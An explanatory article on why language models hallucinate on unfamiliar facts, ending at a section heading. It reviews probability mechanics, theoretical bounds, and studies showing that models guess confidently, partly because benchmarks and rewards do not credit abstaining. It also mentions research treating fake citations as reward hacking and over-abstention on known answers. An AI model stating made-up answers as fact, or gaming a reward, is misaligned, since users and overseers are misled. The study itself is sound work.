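# Why language models hallucinate on unfamiliar content, and whether low output probability signals missing knowledge

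## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact, and what is an output probability?

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. It can answer many factual questions without a document or search engine because training on an enormous amount of text has shaped its parameters, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. Language models also produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. They have particular trouble with unfamiliar content, meaning questions that need facts the model cannot produce reliably. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, cites studies in which models performed poorly on unfamiliar topics while their confidence stayed high. Training a model further on facts it lacks can add to the errors.

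### From text to probabilities

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the word "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program picks one token, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives high probability to "Charles" and then, after "Charles", to "Darwin".

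Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token of a huge corpus, mostly web text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the true next token more probable. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The result is a base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same penalty to example prompts paired with target answers, which teaches the model to answer a question instead of continuing the text. In the last stage, people mark which of two responses they prefer, and reinforcement learning or a related method shifts the model towards the preferred kind.

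Jurafsky and Martin point out that training a model to predict text rewards predictable, coherent text but cannot enforce that the text is true. Training also doesn't store facts as separate entries that a researcher could look up. Researchers usually test which facts a model has learned through closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from its parameters alone.

### The probability of an answer

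Most answers run to several tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and all earlier answer tokens in place:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × P(token 3 | question, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Suppose the capital of Tavoria, an invented island state, is New Carrow Bay, and each word of the name is one token. When asked "What is the capital of Tavoria?", a model gives "New" a probability of 0.5. It gives "Carrow" a probability of 0.9 after "New", and "Bay" a probability of 0.8 after "New Carrow". The whole answer has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36.

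The text a user sees depends on the decoding method, the rule for picking tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. If the alternatives to "New" at the first step are "Port" (0.3) and "Lake" (0.2), greedy decoding always produces "New", then "Carrow", then "Bay", although the answer's probability is only 0.36. Sampling draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so it produces New Carrow Bay in about 36 of 100 attempts. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, while pure sampling picks too many odd tokens because rare tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. Developers therefore often adjust sampling with a parameter called temperature.

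Temperature sampling divides every logit by a number τ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely token. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at τ = 10. For the Tavorian capital, if a single rival token has all the remaining probability at each of the second and third steps, the chance of sampling New Carrow Bay is about 0.61 at τ = 0.5 and about 0.21 at τ = 2. Changing τ leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so how often a model answers correctly depends partly on the decoding settings, which differ between studies.

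The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer. A ten-token answer with a probability of 0.9 at every step has a total probability of about 0.35. That is slightly below the total for "New Carrow Bay", even though none of that answer's three tokens had a probability above 0.9 and the first had only 0.5. Researchers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.71 for "New Carrow Bay" and 0.9 for the longer answer. The product is also the probability of one exact string. "New Carrow Bay" and "The city of New Carrow Bay" are the same answer to a reader, but the model divides its probability between them.

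Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outputs. In bits, it is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over those outputs. At the first step of the Tavorian answer, the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give an entropy of 1.49 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three options. At the second step, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.47 bits. Entropy is attractive as a warning signal because one can compute it without knowing the right answer. For the same reason, it cannot be used to detect a confident error, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong town has very low entropy.

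### Hallucination and abstention

A hallucination is generally a fluent statement by a model that is factually false, though some authors use the term more broadly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) combines the competing definitions by defining hallucination as an inaccurate internal model of the world that shows in the output. It calls for every evaluation to name the "world" it checks against, which is the source document for a summary and the facts themselves for a closed-book question. Factual errors are the kind at issue here.

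Several fine-tuning studies define hallucination much more narrowly. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) counts only wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. It follows the experimental design of *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which likewise restricts the term to facts that the model knew after pre-training. Suppose a base model correctly answers New Carrow Bay and its fine-tuned successor answers Port Alder. The second answer is a hallucination in both the broad and narrow senses. If the base model never produced New Carrow Bay, Port Alder is still false, but the narrow definition excludes it. Rates in the narrow sense therefore measure damage to old knowledge, not how often a model invents answers about things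 it never learned.

Even the narrow sense covers two cases. The fine-tuned model may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact in its parameters but output something else. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and count them together.

A model can also abstain, or decline to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know". Abstaining avoids a false statement but gives no information, so a fair evaluation should report both the share of questions a model answered and its accuracy on those. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and under greedy decoding a model produces it only if each of its tokens is the most probable at its step. A flat distribution over towns does not by itself make those tokens the most probable.

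### Three tests of knowing

According to *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025), the most common test of whether a language model knows a fact is whether it answers the corresponding question correctly. An early version of this test used fill-in-the-blank sentences such as "The capital of Germany is __". *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) explains why one correct answer is not enough. A model may complete that sentence with "Berlin" and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". A single correct answer may also be a lucky guess, which most philosophers would not count as knowledge.

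Knowledge can also be defined by how a model ranks possible answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) argue that a single generated answer is a poor basis for judging what a model knows, because it varies with the decoding method and the phrasing. They score all plausible candidate answers and measure how often a right one scores above a wrong one. Comparing answers is essential because, as Fierro and colleagues note, most models could give fairly high probability to any grammatical sentence. The score can be the output probability or a quantity computed from the network's internal activations. The second option lets researchers look for knowledge that never reaches the output.

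Under a stricter standard, a model knows a fact only if it gives the right answer however the question is worded. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) calls a fact prompt-agnostic if the right answer's probability exceeds a threshold under every phrasing, prompt-sensitive if under only some, and unanswerable if under none. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* builds on a similar scheme and notes that in practice one can test only a limited set of phrasings. The benchmark's threshold is above 0.5, so New Carrow Bay, at 0.36, fails it under the first wording of the question, even though greedy decoding returns it every time.

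The Tavorian capital example shows how widely the tests' results can differ. Suppose that rewording the question as "Name Tavoria's capital city" shifts the first-step probabilities slightly, to 0.45 for "Port", 0.40 for "New" and 0.15 for "Lake", and leaves the probabilities at later steps unchanged. After "Port", the model divides its probability among three towns, at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The whole answers then have the following probabilities.

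| Answer | "What is the capital of Tavoria?" | "Name Tavoria's capital city" |
|---|---|---|
| New Carrow Bay (right) | 0.360 | 0.288 |
| Port Alder | 0.120 | 0.180 |
| Port Senn | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| Port Wick | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| Lake Orrin | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Other answers that begin with "New" | 0.140 | 0.112 |

Greedy decoding answers the first question correctly. On the second, it picks "Port", the most probable first token, and ends up with Port Alder, even though the correct answer, New Carrow Bay, is more probable as a whole. A researcher who tests what the model produces would therefore conclude that it knows the fact if they used the first wording, and that it doesn't if they used the second. Ranking whole answers by probability puts the right one first for both wordings. The model fails a test that requires a correct answer under every phrasing.

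The tests can also disagree in the other direction. If New Carrow Bay had a probability of 0.05 and four wrong towns had 0.2 each, it would rank below all four, yet a researcher who sampled a hundred answers would almost certainly see it. Whether that counts as production depends on how many attempts the test allows. We can't determine by experiment which test measures "real" knowledge, because the choice is partly one of definition. Fierro and colleagues asked 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists about several philosophical definitions of knowledge, and the two groups preferred different ones.

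### Two linked questions

Why do language models produce falsehoods about subjects that rarely appeared in their training data, and why can fine-tuning them on facts they don't know make this worse? Does a low probability for an answer mean that the model lacks the relevant knowledge?

Low output probability can have causes other than missing knowledge. The model may have spread its probability over several wordings of one answer, or over several valid answers. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question or the data, as when an ambiguous prompt has more than one valid answer. It adds that many current methods do not distinguish the two. The model may also have learned the fact but have trouble retrieving it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*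 (2026) reviews evidence that some hallucinations are failures to retrieve or apply knowledge under a particular prompt. One example is the reversal curse, in which a model that learned a fact in one direction cannot reliably answer questions that ask for it in the other direction.

Whether researchers label a fact as known can depend on the probability the model gives the right answer. In their fine-tuning experiments, Gekhman and colleagues used a method called SliCK, which labels a fact Unknown if the base model never gives the right answer in 170 attempts, 10 greedy and 160 sampled, over ten different prompts. If the right answer has a 1% chance on each sampled attempt, it appears at least once in 160 attempts about four times in five, so the fact usually counts as Known. At 0.1%, it appears about one time in seven, so the same fact usually counts as Unknown.

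Gekhman and colleagues call the assessment of a model's knowledge an open problem, since there is no ground truth to check it against. In their own check, models fine-tuned on other facts correctly answered at most 3.2% of the test questions labelled Unknown, so the label does predict failure. But this check also relies on the model's outputs, so it can't distinguish an absent fact from one that is stored but almost never produced. If models sometimes give low probability to facts they have stored, then experiments on "unknown" facts have mixed stored facts with absent ones, and any account of why such facts do harm has to allow for that.

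## Why does a model guess about rare facts instead of saying it does not know?

Writers who mention a person's birthday nearly always give a date. A base model learns to imitate such writing, so after the words "was born on" it assigns nearly all its probability to dates, even if the right one never appeared in its training data. Later training can make "I don't know" more probable, but the model often still guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time. The paper traces such errors to pre-training and argues that they persist because the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

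### Facts that appear only once

The argument about pre-training grew out of *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by two of the same researchers (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). They considered an idealised model that learns from independent documents and generates text without a prompt. The documents contain no errors and at most one "factoid" each, meaning an arbitrary piece of information whose truth one cannot infer from other text, such as who ate a tuna sandwich, where, when and why. Kalai and Vempala proved that even under these conditions, a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods at a certain rate.

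The proof uses an old result about sampling. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 12 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet in the notebook is then about 12%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, an idea of Alan Turing's that I. J. Good published in 1953. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in a corpus estimates how often new text will contain a fact that the corpus lacks. Kalai and Vempala showed that, for at least 99% of possible training sets,

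hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / possible false ones) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. A model is calibrated in their sense if the factoids to which it gives a certain probability occur, on average, with that frequency in real text. They define this over facts instead of tokens, so that different wordings of one fact count together. If half of all posts about lunch contain a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half the lunches it describes.

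The simple form of the bound also assumes that no unseen factoid is much more probable than the rest. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that without this assumption the error term grows with the corpus, so the bound guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough.

### From generating text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer prompts and can abstain. They compared generation with a task called Is-It-Valid, where the goal is to label each response valid or invalid. Every plausible response is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Half the examples in the task are valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

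Any language model can do this task. One labels a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. For a model without prompts, the theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid examples that it labels wrongly. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total that the training text gives to the same responses. The version with prompts replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The theorem assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible responses, but nothing about the network's architecture.

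For example, if "I don't know" is excluded as an answer, a birthday that never appeared in training has one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so every date is labeled "invalid". That label is wrong only for the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date exceeds the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

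The proof handles responses above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold has a generation probability of more than 1/|E| but makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the labelling mistakes are valid responses that the model rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the training text, and hence 15% of the test. If δ is 0, the model also puts 30% of its probability below the threshold. Valid responses can account for only a little of that 30%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors.

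The argument therefore depends heavily on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the pre-training loss as one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If δ were large, this rescaling would reduce the loss, so training that has reached a local minimum should leave δ near zero, provided the network can represent the rescaling. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning but matched it less closely afterwards. This evidence is indirect because calibration over four options is a different property from δ.

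The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always responds "I don't know" never errs, but it imitates its training text very poorly if that text answers the same questions with dates. Its δ is then 1, and the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a system that combines a calculator with a database of answered questions and abstains on everything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

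*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this account with a more pessimistic proof by Xu and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable ground truth on all inputs. They define hallucination as any inconsistency with the ground truth, so failing to answer would seem to count too. Their proof therefore doesn't rule out a model that abstains whenever it would otherwise be wrong.

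### The singleton rate

For facts such as birthdays, one can estimate the minimum error rate from the training data alone. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, random among the possible answers and independent of the answers to all other questions, with only one way to write it. The training text answers some questions and responds "I don't know" to others. A singleton is a question that the text answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, any base model then satisfies

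err ≥ sr − 2/(smallest number of errors per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthdays. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next birthday question from the same source has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the corpus never gave. The model's probabilities cannot depend on a date it never saw, so whatever date it names has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The errors need not concern the birthdays that appeared once, since a model could memorise those.

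For this corpus, with δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18%. With a million statements and the same singleton rate, the minimum is less than 8%, because the term with √N is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model achieves an error rate very close to sr, at most 20.1% in the larger corpus, so no minimum above 20.1% can be guaranteed for that corpus under their assumptions.

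The singleton rate is a percentage of statements, not of people. If the other 80 million statements all concerned two million celebrities, 20 million of the 22 million people (91%) would be singletons, but the singleton rate would still be 20%. The calculation assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. Users who ask mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

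### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers facts that follow no pattern. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the corpus, so a model can get a new case right. Many facts lie in between. A person's name, for example, gives some evidence of their nationality, so a guess does better than chance, and the singleton rate would overstate the errors.

Facts that appear repeatedly also fall outside the bound, yet models get some of them wrong. Kalai and Vempala note that the title of a published paper usually appears in several places, such as its authors' CVs and publication indexes. They conclude that there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. They suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since the parameters must also encode many other kinds of information.

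Studies of real models found that accuracy falls as facts become rarer. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that models answered a question more accurately when more pre-training documents were relevant to it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) found a similar pattern using Wikipedia page views as a measure of popularity. Both results match the direction of the effect that the theory predicts. But because accuracy improves gradually with frequency, models also miss facts they have met several times, which the singleton rate does not explain. Some of those facts may be in the parameters even though the model fails to produce them.

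Other errors have little to do with missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. Kalai and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's errors to its poor fit for the task, partly because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. Their general theorem covers such errors, since a model that misjudges whether many letter counts are correct must also generate wrong ones, but the singleton rate is irrelevant to them.

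A common association in text can also lead a model to a wrong answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate: Testing Reasoning Against Priors* tested this with pairs of similar scientists. The researchers generated a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. In one example, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. Text links Einstein with relativity so often that a model may choose him despite the "not".

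Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models answered 2,925 such questions without web search. Their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% in the version that gave only the candidates' names. The models made many errors even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. A second test consisted of 500 everyday choices, each with one option that looked natural but violated a practical constraint in the question. Claude chose wrongly in 16.2% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Gemini in 3.6% and DeepSeek in 36.4%.

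The study also gives a formal explanation, in which the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's grows with how much more often the wrong answer's association appeared in pre-training. The derivation assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are better evidence, and they imply that a false answer about a scientist does not prove that the model lacked the fact. They also imply that the singleton rate sets a minimum for only one kind of error, and that other kinds add to the total.

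### Why "I don't know" stays improbable

The error rate in these theorems is the total probability the model assigns to errors, so it describes answers sampled at temperature 1, and another decoding method could do better. Suppose 10% of the answers in the training text to birthday questions about obscure people were "I don't know", and a calibrated model matched that rate. Each date would then have a probability of about 0.0025, compared with 0.1 for "I don't know", so a program that picked the most probable whole response would always abstain. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, would also abstain unless some first token of a date, such as a month, had a probability above 0.1.

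Models rarely see people admit ignorance in the text they learn from. Kalai and Vempala note that a writer who starts a sentence stating a fact seldom ends it by admitting to having no idea. People who don't know a stranger's birthday mostly write nothing about it. Post-training can teach models to say they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so more because most tests give no credit for abstaining.

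Under ordinary scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so any guess with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, the expected score is p − L(1 − p), which is positive only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Guessing then beats abstaining only above 50% confidence for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

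| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/365 (a random birthday) | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.28 | −1.56 | −5.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Abstaining earns 0 in every column. The second row uses the probability of New Carrow Bay, the correct answer in the Tavorian capital example. If that probability is a fair estimate of the chance of being right, a model should give the answer in an ordinary test and abstain under any of the three penalties.

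Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, but they suspect that it too may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. They think a separate hallucination test would have less effect, because developers would still choose models by the many tests that reward guessing.

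### How often models guess

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy across all questions than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But it answered almost every question, and only 24% of its answers were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. If each correct answer earned 1 point and each error lost 1, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4. Both would have done better by abstaining on every question, which would score 0. The choice of score therefore changes which model ranks higher, but this comparison can't establish that accuracy-based tests made o4-mini guess, because the two models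 differ in many other ways.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, updates the theory and tests a simple method for reducing hallucination on four models from late 2025 or slightly earlier: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers each of the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

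The researchers then told the models how abstentions would be scored. An abstention earned 0, 50, 75 or 90% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentives as penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the credit rose, and this time the method improved every model's score at every level. When abstaining earned no credit, the researchers used a variant in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The models were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. The experiment used default settings and was not a controlled ranking of the models.

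The blog Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, a later model, has 57% accuracy and a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. These figures are compatible only if the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly. GPT-5.5 would then have answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on about 6%. The blog is a secondary source, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a model can know more and still rarely abstain.

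### Is it really a matter of incentives?

The theorem about pre-training is proved, so one can dispute only its assumptions, but the claim about tests depends on how developers behave. They choose data, architectures and training methods partly by benchmark scores, so a bias in the scores could plausibly affect all of them. OpenAI itself says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The *Nature* experiment shows that changing the scoring can reverse the verdict on a method for reducing hallucination, but it does not show whether developers would then adopt such methods. Developers could also reward abstention directly in reinforcement learning, regardless of how public benchmarks are scored.

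*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the theory gives two causes of guessing, a fact the model cannot retrieve and a reward for not abstaining, but does not separate them empirically. Its experiment compares requests about obscure but real material with requests that have no right answer. The model is about equally poor at answering both, but the honest response differs, so the experiment can study the effect of incentives with ability held nearly constant. Comparisons such as OpenAI's cannot do this.

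A more basic objection is that a language model never decides between answering and abstaining. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a model only computes the next token, so incentives can change the style of its output but cannot remove the need to hallucinate. A model does only compute the next token, and saying that it "prefers" to guess can mislead. But training can still make the words "I don't know" more or less probable, and the abstention rates of OpenAI's two models, 52% and 1%, differ far too much to be a matter of style.

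## What decides the answer when a question goes beyond what the model knows?

Models with about the same amount of knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned one base model, Llama 2 7B, several times, changing only how training treated the questions it could not answer. On new questions of that kind, one version made up answers, another responded "I don't know", and a third, on a four-option test, split its guesses between B and C. All versions started with the same knowledge, so the difference came from fine-tuning.

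### One guess for every unfamiliar question

Kang and colleagues first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model by giving the model a few solved examples followed by the question. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects with options A to D, the unfamiliarity score is the negative logarithm of the probability the base model assigned to the correct letter. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers, the score is the number of wrong answers in 12 samples.

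A training question counts as unfamiliar if it scores above 0.36 on MMLU (a probability below about 0.70 for the right letter) or above 6 on TriviaQA. These cut-offs are much looser than the 170 failed attempts SliCK requires. A trivia question that the base model gets right five times out of 12 is unfamiliar by these cut-offs, but SliCK would almost certainly label it Known.

For a familiar question, the base model already associates the question with its answer, and fine-tuning can build on that. For an unfamiliar question there is little to build on, but the model can still reduce its loss by learning what kind of response usually goes with such questions. Kang and colleagues call the best response of this sort an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

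P_unf = the distribution P(y) that minimises Σ L(P(y), sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples

Here y is a response, sᵢ is the training signal for example i (a target answer or a reward function), and L is the loss. P(y) doesn't depend on the question, which makes the guess blind. The hypothesis is that the model learns P_unf for the unfamiliar training examples and falls back on it when it later gets unfamiliar questions.

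When a model can't tell which answer is correct, it minimizes its supervised fine-tuning loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer is the target. Suppose the correct answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions are spread evenly over A to D. A model that gives each letter a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. If it instead gives B 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, its loss is about 0.03 when B is correct but 4.6 in the other three quarters of cases, for an average of about 3.5.

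A similar idea appeared earlier in work on networks without pre-training. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found that as inputs move further from the training data, a network's predictions often converge on a constant, close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. That constant reflects the whole training set, whereas Kang and colleagues argue that in a fine-tuned language model it reflects only the unfamiliar examples.

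### Changing the targets

The MMLU experiment distinguishes these two possibilities. Kang and colleagues trained one model on each of two datasets, both made up of half familiar and half unfamiliar questions. In the first dataset, the target answers in both halves were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. The second had the same familiar half, but the targets in its unfamiliar half were 50% B and 50% C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C. If the second model had fallen back on the average of its whole training set, its probabilities would have ended up near 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D.

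Fine-tuning data also affects how evenly a model spreads its probability across the answers to a question it knows nothing about. On a thoroughly unfamiliar question, the first model gives its top letter a probability of about 0.25 and the second gives its top letter about 0.5, although neither knows the answer. If every unfamiliar target had been B, the formula predicts that the model would pick B with near certainty.

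Kang and colleagues trained three models on TriviaQA. The first learned the true answer to every question, familiar or not. The second learned the true answers to familiar questions and "I don't know" for unfamiliar ones. The third learned "I don't know" for the same number of questions as the second, but these were chosen regardless of familiarity. As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second abstained more often, while the third model's behaviour did not change.

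The third model saw "I don't know" in training exactly as often as the second, but it abstained on questions it could have answered and answered others it should have declined. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the second model's behavior, and which questions are paired with "I don't know" matters more than the number of such pairs. This comparison also implies that something inside the network already differs between familiar and unfamiliar questions, because the second model applied what it had learned to questions it had not seen in training.

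The first condition resembles ordinary fine-tuning, in which developers collect correct answers without checking whether the base model knows them. If the hypothesis is right, every example the model can't answer teaches it to make a specific, confident-looking claim when it doesn't know the answer. Kang and colleagues did not test whether those examples also make the model get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

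For free-form answers, the model's guess must depend at least on the kind of question, since a model asked who wrote an unfamiliar novel names a person rather than producing a random target from its training set. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) provides some evidence from testing four instruction-tuned models on facts about invented subjects, where any specific answer is a hallucination. Hallucinations were more common for relations that are closer to linear (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84), meaning roughly that one simple transformation leads from the model's representation of any subject to that of the answer. The proposed reason is that such a transformation yields a plausible answer even for an unfamiliar subject. If so, the guess depends on the relation in the question as well as on the fine-tuning data.

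### Paying a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own responses instead of giving it a target answer, and training makes well-rewarded responses more probable. When the model doesn't know the answer, its blind guess therefore becomes whatever response earns the highest average reward across unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0. On MMLU, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E. Both runs started from models that already abstained often, about 50% of the time on MMLU and 40% on TriviaQA. This matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces.

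A blind guess among four letters is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. That is better than the −3 for abstaining under the first scheme, but worse than the 0 for abstaining under the second. As questions became less familiar, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed at random, while those trained under the second increasingly abstained.

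More generally, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining scores 0, answering is better only if p is above 0.6. When abstaining scores −3, any guess is at least as good as abstaining. A trivia answer with a 1% chance of being right scores −2.95 on average, only 0.05 more than abstaining, but the models learned to guess on TriviaQA too.

This is stronger evidence about incentives than the comparison of OpenAI's two models, because the base model, the questions and the algorithm were the same. It shows that a reward can make a small model trained for a single task guess.

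Later work has used similar rewards on newer models. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When abstentions and errors received the same reward, the model soon almost stopped abstaining, while the three-level reward preserved abstention. The training algorithm samples several responses to each question and compares their scores. Abstaining becomes less probable if some response is right, because it scores below that response, and more probable if all the answers are wrong, because it then scores highest. The model can therefore learn to abstain selectively without anyone labelling the questions in advance.

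*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for an error. Taken alone, this reward favours abstaining on everything, because an abstention always earns 1 and an answer earns 1 only if it is right. Yet after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure entities, and on 27.5% from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than a relative 15%. The proposed explanation is that the easiest way to earn the reward while changing the model as little as possible is to keep the confident answers and replace the doubtful ones with admissions of uncertainty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining and found that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe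 loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

### When the penalty silences answers the model knows

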